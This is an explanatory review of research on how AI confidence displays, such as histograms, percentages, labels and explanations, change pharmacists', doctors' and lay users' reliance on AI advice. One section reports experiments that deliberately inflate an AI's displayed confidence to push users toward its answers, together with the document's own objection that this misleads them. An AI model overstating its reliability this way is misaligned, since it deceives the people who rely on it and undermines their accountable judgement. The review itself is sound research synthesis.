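American pharmacists check that each vial contains the prescribed pills before it leaves the pharmacy. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI prototype for this task on 30 licensed pharmacists. The screen showed a reference photo of the right drug next to a photo of a filled vial, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the vial. Each pharmacist did 100 checks with AI help and 100 without.

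The researchers randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to receive point advice, which consisted of check marks showing whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other 15 saw the check marks plus a histogram of the model's probabilities. To produce the histogram, the model analysed each photo 50 times, with random parts of its network switched off each time. If the 50 results differ, the prediction is uncertain.

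In normal use, this model identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. The researchers chose photos so that it identified only 79 out of 100, because otherwise the pharmacists would rarely have seen it fail. In three of the 21 failures, the vial did contain a wrong drug, so the AI's advice was still right. It therefore gave bad advice 18 times in 100. The table shows how often the pharmacists decided correctly.

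| Case | Number per 100 | No AI | Check marks | Check marks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI objects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI objects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the histogram made about one more mistake per 100 checks than those who saw only check marks. They approved about half as many wrong drugs (about 1.2 of the 24, against 2.3) but rejected almost two thirds more correctly filled vials (about 5.7 of the 76, against 3.5). Without AI, pharmacists approved about 4.5 wrong drugs and rejected about 4.1 correctly filled vials. In this mix of cases, the histogram is better than check marks alone for anyone who thinks that giving a patient the wrong drug is more than about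 twice as bad as checking a vial again.

Lester and colleagues emphasise a different benefit, concluding that the histogram protected pharmacists from bad advice to approve a wrong drug. They cite the 83.3% against 76.7%, but each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so these figures represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Pharmacists without AI caught 81.2% of wrong drugs, so even the better figure shows little more than that the bad advice did no harm.

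Nearly all of the reduction in dangerous mistakes came from the 22 cases in which the AI rightly objected. In those cases, which gave 330 decisions per group, pharmacists who saw the histogram followed the warning more often. The histogram's better-supported benefit is therefore that pharmacists ignored fewer correct warnings. There is very little evidence that it also made them less likely to trust false reassurance from the AI.

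The researchers suggest that the histogram made pharmacists doubtful and therefore more cautious, but that fits only the cases in which the AI approved the vial. In those cases, the histogram group rejected more right drugs and more wrong ones. When the AI objected, the group rejected more of the wrong drugs but fewer of the right ones, so they were better at telling good warnings from false alarms. With the histogram, pharmacists made about 1.7 more correct decisions out of 38 when the AI objected and about 2.9 fewer out of 62 when it approved. A program that shows the histogram only when the AI objects would be worth testing.

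These results come from 15 people per display. The histogram group was about seven years younger on average, and only one of its members had more than 20 years' experience, compared with five in the other group. These differences could also help explain why the histogram group was faster, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds depending on the kind of case. Comparisons with unaided work are also weakened because the checks without AI used different photos. The order of the photos within each block was the same for everyone.

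### From the trial to the pharmacy

In a real pharmacy, the AI would be right far more often and wrong drugs would be much rarer. In the trial, 24% of vials held the wrong drug, whereas Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in American community pharmacies. That rate includes every kind of error that got past the pharmacist, so it is only a rough guide to how many vials are wrong before the check, but the order of magnitude is right.

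Suppose that 1.5% of vials contain the wrong drug, that the AI's advice is right in 98.46% of cases of either kind, and that pharmacists react to each kind of case as they did in the trial. Then 10,000 prescriptions would give these results:

| | No AI | Check marks | Check marks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs approved | 28 | 13 | 6 |
| Right drugs rejected | 532 | 106 | 593 |

About 97% of all checks would then be the kind where the histogram did worst, in which the drug is right and the AI approves it, compared with 60% in the trial. For each additional wrong drug they stopped, pharmacists would needlessly reject about 75 more correct ones, instead of two. The average community pharmacy dispensed 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. At that volume, pharmacists using the histogram would reject about 59 more correct vials every week and stop about four more wrong drugs every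 five weeks.

A second look could still be worthwhile, because it takes little time and the wrong drug can put a patient in hospital. But pharmacists already spend 30% to 48% of their time on verification, and a pharmacy might prevent more errors by using the extra time for something else.

The biggest uncertainty is whether pharmacists would keep behaving as they did in the trial. They saw the AI give bad advice in almost one case in five, which is a good reason to examine every approval. With an AI that errs once or twice in 100 cases, they would probably stop doubting its approvals and make fewer needless rejections. They might also stop looking closely at the pills and miss more of the AI's rare mistakes. Lester and colleagues note that attention fades in long, repetitive work, and a session of about an hour is a poor test of that.

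### Medical students and a second option

The idea that probabilities protect people from bad advice is older than these experiments. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues to support it, but *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) lists the same study among those with mixed results.

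Khanna and colleagues tested the idea on 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The advice came from GPT-4o, a language model that answered 73.4% of the questions in the test bank correctly. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. Two groups got point advice, such as "AI recommends medication B". The other two saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. In each format, one group also got a written explanation. Before and after the advice, students distributed 100 percentage points among the five drugs each time, and they earned more money for putting more points on the right drug. "Accuracy" in the table is the average share of points on the right drug after the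 advice.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

The first two rows, both without explanations, differ only in whether the students saw probabilities. Seeing them made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Students who saw probabilities put 7.8 points more on the right drug when the AI was wrong, but 3.3 points less on it when the AI was right. These effects cancelled out because the AI was right almost three times as often as it was wrong.

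The value of this format therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If students reacted in the same way to other systems, showing probabilities would raise their average accuracy when the AI is right less than about 70% of the time and lower it when the AI is right more often. As with the pharmacists, a display that makes people somewhat more doubtful of all advice does more harm as the advice improves. To avoid this, the display must raise doubt mainly about wrong advice, which requires confidence figures with good discrimination.

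Explanations raised overall accuracy in both formats but also made wrong advice more persuasive. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points in the probability format and 3.1 points in the point format, though the second drop could be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues infer that probabilities amplify the harm from explanations. They suggest that students are suspicious of a bare "70%" until a fluent explanation removes the ambiguity. GPT-4o's explanations are equally fluent for right and wrong answers, so students can't use fluency to judge whether the advice is right.

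Students who saw wrong advice with both probabilities and an explanation still did slightly better than students who saw the same advice with neither (11.6% against 10.4%), and better than those who saw it with an explanation alone (7.3%), so these results don't show that probabilities are dangerous when combined with an explanation. The explanation removed most of the protection that the probabilities had given. Students with point advice had less accuracy to lose, because they had already put almost 90% of their points on wrong drugs. The explanation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points more with probabilities than with point advice, but this difference may be chance, since the published standard errors imply that it is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

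A second analysis gives the amplification claim some support. The researchers used how far each student's answer moved to infer how accurate the student was treating the AI as being. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, probabilities made students more cautious. They treated the AI as more than 73% accurate in 63.5% of answers with probabilities, compared with 75.8% with point advice. Explanations undid this effect, raising the figure for probabilities to 76.2% and leaving the figure for point advice nearly unchanged at 77.0%.

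The percentages themselves may not explain all of the protection, for two reasons. First, the probability format also named a second drug. When the AI's first choice was wrong, its second may have been right, and a student who moved some points to it would score better without thinking about uncertainty. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as carrying the same information, which is true only in their simplified model, where the AI's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other four drugs. Second, a student who simply copied a 70–30 split would put fewer points on the AI's first choice than one who trusted point advice completely. A doctor, however, has to prescribe a drug, and going from 95% to 80% in favour of the same drug would not change the prescription.

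Practising doctors may also react differently from students. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) judged invented breast cases that came with an AI estimate of the patient's risk. They chose the right management in 84.0% of cases when the estimate fitted the case and 67.3% when it did not. Junior residents accounted for nearly all of the drop, while senior residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. If experience protects doctors this well from wrong estimates, the students' results exaggerate both the harm from bad advice and how much a display could protect against it.

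### Dermatologists and a label

An AI system can also express its confidence in words, and developers often combine this with an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested such a combination on 116 clinicians, including 82 board-certified dermatologists and 33 residents. The researchers cite a large 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical professionals mostly ignored an AI system's explanations of its skin diagnoses, and they designed their own explanations to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning.

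Each clinician judged 15 close-up images of skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless mole. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features the AI had detected, outlined them on the image, and described the evidence for each as "strong" or "some". Evidence counted as strong if the feature's score, which the researchers had corrected for poor calibration, was above 0.7.

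| | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis, explanation and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that clinicians diagnosed correctly. The AI's diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. Adding the explanation and label changed it by less than a percentage point, which could be due to chance, but clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often. They also agreed more often with its wrong diagnoses, though this increase was not statistically significant.

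On average, clinicians were about 12% more confident in their diagnoses than with the AI's diagnosis alone, and they trusted the AI's decisions about 18% more. Since their diagnoses were hardly any better, most of this extra confidence was unjustified, unless they had been too unsure of themselves before. This could matter in a clinic, where a dermatologist who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

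These results reflect the whole package, so they don't isolate the label's effect. Comparing readings within the final round comes closer. The AI had strong evidence for at least one feature in 1,218 of the 1,714 readings (the confident cases) and for none in the other 496 (the uncertain cases). A useful label should make clinicians trust the AI less in the uncertain cases, but their average trust was 6.96 out of 10 in those cases and 6.95 in the confident ones. Their confidence in their own diagnosis was 0.13 points lower in the uncertain cases, but it had already been 0.07 points lower in those cases in the previous round, when they had no label.

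The wording of the label may explain this result, because it described the evidence for a feature, such as an irregular vessel pattern, rather than the chance that the diagnosis was right. Clinicians had to infer that a diagnosis without any "strong" evidence was uncertain. A tutorial video explained the scheme, but someone reading quickly could still take "some evidence" as support for the diagnosis. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a label attached directly to the advice, such as "low confidence: melanoma".

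### What radiologists say influences them

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) describes a small study in which percentages were attached directly to the diagnosis. BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading findings on mammograms, and category 4 means suspicious enough for a biopsy. Four radiologists in Munich classified 200 such findings as benign or malignant, and biopsies had established the right answer for each.

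The radiologists first decided without help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its prediction with a certainty between 0% and 100%. Their accuracy was 75.0% alone, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% once they had also seen the prediction and certainty. Each radiologist changed an answer about 21 times on average, and 64% of the changes were to the right diagnosis.

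But the radiologists saw the prediction and its certainty together, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the certainty. The prediction alone might have helped just as much. All four radiologists said that the certainty affected their willingness to change their minds, and that a certainty of 70% to 80%, together with a plausible heatmap, was enough to make them reconsider. Two of them still considered the prediction more important than the certainty. These are opinions about their own reasoning, and people often don't know what influenced them. One could test the effect of certainty by checking whether the radiologists changed their answers more often when the AI disagreed with them at 90% certainty than at 55%.

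AI advice can raise a clinician's confidence even without a confidence score. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms before and after seeing AI results. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings and changed only their confidence in another 325. Over all readings, confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times. So if clinicians feel surer after seeing advice with a confidence score, the advice alone may be the reason.

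### What the meta-analysis found

Reviewers disagree about whether confidence displays deserve more research. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and recommended trials of interfaces that make uncertainty visible. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that displaying confidence made no significant difference and suggested that researchers might "de-emphasize this line of inquiry".

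Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and crowd workers. The main measure compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, people using AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, though they beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect. The dermatologists fit this pattern. They scored 66% alone and 72% with the AI's diagnosis, while the AI scored 81% by itself on the full set of test images.

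| | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence displayed | 101 | +0.59 | −0.12 |
| Confidence not displayed | 269 | +0.66 | −0.29 |

Confidence displays look slightly helpful by the stricter comparison and slightly harmful by the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Results also varied widely between experiments, and chance in sampling participants accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the stricter measure.

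This is weak evidence that confidence displays have no effect, because it compares different experiments. Those that displayed confidence may have used easier tasks, better AI or more skilled participants. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed the better one alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, they fell short of it by 0.54. Because these results differ by 1.00, the apparent advantage of 0.17 for confidence displays could appear even if the displays had no effect. This would happen if the share of experiments in which people were better than the AI was 17 percentage points higher among those that displayed confidence. The randomised comparisons among pharmacists and students are much smaller, but they do not have this problem.

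An overall performance score also hides the opposite effects found in those two experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are. Such a measure could reverse the conclusion about whether a display helps a pharmacy or a breast clinic.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews research on people who check AI output and concludes that numerical confidence does not reliably help them judge when to trust AI and can increase overreliance. Both findings are consistent with the trade-offs above, since a high number will encourage people to follow the advice and a low one will discourage them, whether or not the advice is right.

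People might use confidence scores better if they could learn how reliable the scores are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice and no feedback. Participants in such an experiment have no way to find out whether the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

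Results were 0.34 standard deviations better in the experiments with feedback, though the plausible range runs from just below zero to 0.69. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they appeared to do better than either alone, by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain and rests on only 24 results. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues also did not test whether feedback makes confidence scores specifically more useful.

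## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong, and can training or workflow limit the harm?

A display that overstates an AI system's reliability produces overreliance, and one that understates it produces underreliance. Suppose a doctor is 75% sure that an X-ray is normal, the AI's answer is "pneumothorax", and she goes with whichever of the two is more confident. If the screen shows 85% but such answers are right only 65% of the time, she replaces her own judgement with a less reliable one. If the screen shows 65% but such answers are right 85% of the time, she rejects advice she should have taken. Her use of the number is sensible in both cases, and the errors occur because the number is wrong.

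### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both effects in 126 members of the public. Participants guessed whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three randomly assigned groups, but its average displayed confidence differed between them.

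| Average confidence shown | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the displayed confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people lost roughly two fifths of the benefit. The group shown inflated confidence scored 41% on the researchers' measure of following wrong advice, compared with 28% for the group shown correct confidence. The group shown deflated confidence rejected more right advice. Only about a quarter of people in these two miscalibrated groups noticed a problem. Neither group got feedback, so people could judge the AI only by whether it agreed with them.

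### When the label is wrong about the individual case

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a much larger gap. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a scripted "AI" with high, medium or low confidence, and gave a final answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, compared with the 26% that people had solved unaided in a pilot.

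In eight puzzles the confidence matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. In seven it was mismatched, and in the remaining five it was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 on the mismatched ones.

Participants seem to have followed the confidence label in both sets. When they started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, they gave in 0.46 times as often as they stood firm if the advice was labeled high confidence, and 0.14 times as often if it was labeled low confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and then received right advice, they refused it 0.53 times as often as they accepted it if it was labeled high confidence, and 5.96 times as often if it was labeled low confidence. They therefore rejected most of the right advice that carried a low-confidence label.

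Fregosi and colleagues apply a stricter test than statistical calibration. A calibrated system that is right in 90% of its high-confidence cases is still wrong in the other 10%, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. In their matched puzzles, the system was always right when its confidence was high and always wrong when it was low. Calibrating a real system would not achieve such perfect discrimination, so developers should not expect 20 points from calibration.

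The comparison is also between groups of puzzles, not between two systems. Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle in one session, in the same fixed order, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in difficulty could have affected the result. Over the whole session, the high and low labels were right in 8 of 15 cases, little better than chance, so a participant who had worked this out would have ignored them.

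### Do professionals fall for wrong signals too?

Wrong estimates can mislead doctors, although the evidence for this is less direct. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents, using deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk that were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sensible ones. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For the cancers, the figure fell from 92% to 48%. These junior residents rated their trust in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5, while senior residents rated theirs at 1. A written interpretation accompanied each percentage, so the percentages may not be the only cause of the errors.

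Experience does not reliably protect professionals from wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI, without confidence scores. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists graded 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were right.

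A citation can also act as a confidence signal. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they took its advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But they resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% of the time with one. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already inclined to accept the answer may have been more likely to decide that it did. The citation's own effect could therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

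### How exaggerated confidence can help

If people give good advice too little weight, overstating its reliability can push them closer to the right decision. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) set out to do this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They first recorded how 246 online workers used advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes from census data. The advice was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated. The workers knew its overall accuracy but adjusted their answers only about half the time.

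The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find the rescaling of the AI's confidence that should produce the most accurate final answers. The rescaling raised the displayed confidence and removed the lowest values, so that even weak advice looked fairly strong. It never changed which answer the AI recommended or which cases had the highest confidence.

They then randomly gave new participants, 50 per task, either the original or the inflated figures. Inflation improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks with British participants, inflation raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

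A hypothetical example shows why this works for some people and backfires for others. An AI whose advice is right 80% of the time contradicts two users. Both possible answers are equally likely beforehand, and the AI's evidence is independent of the users' own. One user is a sceptic who gives the AI's evidence a quarter of the proper weight. The other is a literal reader who gives it full weight. The table shows how likely each user thinks the AI's answer is to be right.

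| | Sceptic | Literal reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the advice | 40% | 15% |
| After seeing "80%" | 49%, keeps own answer | 41%, keeps own answer |
| After seeing "90%" | 54%, switches | 61%, switches |
| Correct probability | 73% | 41% |

The inflated figure helps the sceptic, who would be right in 73 of 100 such cases after switching and in 27 otherwise. It harms the literal reader, whose right answers fall from 59 to 41. Inflating the figure improves decisions overall only if sceptics are common and the AI is clearly better than its users.

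That probably explains why Li and colleagues found harm on a similar task. Their AI recognised 70% of the cities and people alone managed about 65%, so there was little good advice that people would otherwise have ignored. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the AI recognised 87% of the cities and people alone 71%. The gains were also larger on the two tasks where the AI was about 90% accurate than on the two where it was 78% accurate.

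Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, whose own judgement may be as good as the AI's. Inflating the AI's displayed confidence may not suit the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues. They too appeared to underweight the AI's evidence, giving it about a quarter of its proper weight, but they also double-counted the evidence they shared with the AI, and an inflated figure would exaggerate that shared evidence as well.

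### The objection from honesty

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that the AI in their experiments can mislead its users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. A doctor has to answer for her decisions. If she orders an invasive test because the screen showed 90%, when the developer knew the real figure was 80%, she has unknowingly made the developer's decision and will give the patient a false account of the risk. Fregosi and colleagues worry that miscalibrated confidence could shift responsibility away from the people who are supposed to carry it.

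Inflated figures also undermine decision thresholds. A number inflated to offset the average user's scepticism will lead a doctor with a 20% threshold to intervene in cases she would rightly have left alone. The same technique would also benefit a company that profits from extra tests, and Li and colleagues warn that people with vested interests could use it to manipulate decisions.

Overstating the AI's confidence might not work for long. Vodrahalli and colleagues treated each person's behaviour as fixed, but users who notice that answers marked "90%" are often wrong will start to discount the number. A developer who thinks doctors underrate the AI could instead show them its track record, which gives them a reason to trust it without a false number.

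### Can people learn to correct a wrong score?

People learn quickly under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants a cloud of moving coloured dots and an AI's claim about which colour was most common, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then saw the correct answer after each of 50 trials. The colours were actually equally common, so the score was the only useful clue.

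| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with inflated or deflated scores did as well as those with standard ones. They had learned, for example, that 70% from an overconfident system was a bad sign. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw them were still doing poorly in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. For users who get feedback, a consistently overconfident system is therefore less of a problem than one whose confidence is high in the wrong cases.

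Few professionals learn under conditions as favorable as those in the experiment. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal user would have been correct 97% of the time, and participants saw the correct answer immediately. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result. If she dismisses a warning, she may never find out that it was right, so she will learn more about the AI's false alarms than about the warnings she was wrong to dismiss.

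Telling people that the scores are off works less well. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues first told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answers to ten practice photos. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, the measure of following wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, but people also rejected more right advice. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, statistically no different from the 7.2 points without the warning. With the underconfident AI, the warning had no measurable benefit.

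The participants had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages, although its answers were as accurate as before. They knew that the scores were too high but had little basis for estimating how often an answer scored "80%" was correct. Ten practice cases are too few to learn that, especially when the scores stay within 15 points of their average.

### Confidence is contagious

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that users' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and stayed there after they stopped using the AI. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced this effect.

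This creates a problem even for a well-calibrated AI if it is much better than its users. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be cancerous. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were far too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

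Only the group shown the cautious figures became better calibrated; its calibration error fell by about a third. The novices were right about 70% of the time but had given almost half of their answers with at least 90% certainty. Calibrated figures from a 94% accurate AI are also mostly near-certain, so they gave the novices no example of doubt. All three groups got better at telling the cells apart by a similar 3 or 4 points, so the cautious display probably taught people to be less certain in general rather than to recognise difficult cells.

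This could matter for trainees, because Martin found that radiologists with well-calibrated confidence gained more from AI. But the experiment tested only unaided judgement after practice. When people make decisions with the AI's help, the results with city photos suggest that an underconfident display would cause them to reject good advice. A hospital might reasonably use different displays for teaching and for patient care, as long as trainees know which one they are seeing.

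### Teaching professionals about the system

Explaining an AI's limits to radiologists improves their understanding, but it is unclear whether the explanation changes what they do. For *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 participants from seven Dutch hospitals, including 16 radiologists and three residents. Each participant looked for lung nodules on seven CT scans, first alone and then with AI, which gave 140 assessments.

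Before starting, everyone took a tutorial that used three example scans to show what the system could do and where it tended to fail. Half also had to answer questions about the system and received feedback on their answers. Later, half of the participants also saw each nodule's features, such as its size and margins, as an explanation of the AI's output.

The average score on a test about the system rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11 after the tutorial. Radiologists changed their estimate of the cancer risk in 32 of the 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12. Neither the type of tutorial nor the type of output significantly affected how often they changed an assessment. Their follow-up advice was correct 94 times without AI and 100 times with it.

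These results leave open whether training helps. Both groups received a tutorial, so the study compared two kinds of training and had no untrained group. It also recorded only 12 changes to follow-up advice, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

Radiologists have a lot to learn before they can read this display correctly. All participants saw an icon for high, medium or low confidence, together with the percentage of such predictions that were right. The AI was right for 38% of the nodules it classed as malignant with "high confidence", but for 94% of those it classed as benign with "low confidence". A radiologist who went by the icon instead of the percentage would have trusted the less reliable prediction more.

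General courses on AI do not prevent overreliance either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, according to NEJM Clinician. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The group offered ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group offered answers without them. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial did not include any.

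A warning attached to the individual case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

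This randomised result from practising physicians fits the experiments with the public, since a signal that distinguishes good advice from bad is more useful than a general warning. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If the three models tend to make the same errors, they could all pass the same mistake and turn the light green.

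Whether professionals get better at reading such signals over months of use is a separate question. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) recommends showing confidence to pathologists but concludes that its effect on their training needs its own long-term study. The clearest evidence that people can learn to correct for an inaccurate confidence score still comes from members of the public doing a task with a cloud of dots.

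### Does it help to ask the human first?

Asking professionals to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice should make them less likely to adopt it uncritically. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of advice with 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, using conventional resources such as medical reference sites, and then pasted them into the system along with the case. In both groups, the system could then compare the two opinions.

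| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

Physicians who used the AI in either order scored higher than those using conventional resources, a comparison based on the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

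This does not establish that seeing the AI first is safer, because GPT-4 alone scored 87% on average and a physician who simply copied it would have done well. The researchers planted no errors, and the advantage could shrink or reverse with a less accurate system. Even in this study, consulting the AI second lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, or 8%, while raising it in 52.

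The trial also displayed no confidence scores, so it did not test whether committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice protects people from a misleading score. The experiments with the public suggest that this protection is limited. Fregosi et al., Li et al. and Vodrahalli et al. all had participants answer first, but the displayed confidence still changed their decisions.

When physicians answered first, their answers unexpectedly influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues checked in 58 cases whether all three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. They did in 48% of the cases where the AI had received the physician's answers, and in 3% of the cases where it had not, even though the model had been instructed to disregard those answers. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. To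 avoid this, the software could analyse the case before she enters her answer and withhold the result until she has committed to it.

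## Do ranges, charts or hedged wording work better than a single number?

Most of the displays described so far gave a single percentage or a short label. A designer who worries that "70%" looks more exact than it is could add a range, chart the uncertainty, or have the system write "I'm not sure, but this may be a pneumothorax". There is little evidence from practising professionals on any of the three, and the most informative experiments on wording used members of the public.

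### When should a range change a decision?

A range around a probability often shouldn't change what a doctor does. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of a disease. The doctor acts on any risk above 20%, which treats one miss as being as bad as four false alarms. In one version, every patient really has a 30% risk. In the other, half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, but nobody can tell which are which. An accurate display would show a narrow range in the first version and a wide one in the second, but the doctor should act on all 100 patients in both.

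Her best decision is the same in both cases. Either way, 30 of the 100 patients have the disease, so acting on everyone finds 30 cases and causes 70 false alarms. Only the average risk matters, because the expected loss from each option rises or falls in proportion to the probability. The same is true of any yes-or-no decision that depends only on a probability, including a court official's decision based on a risk score shown with a range.

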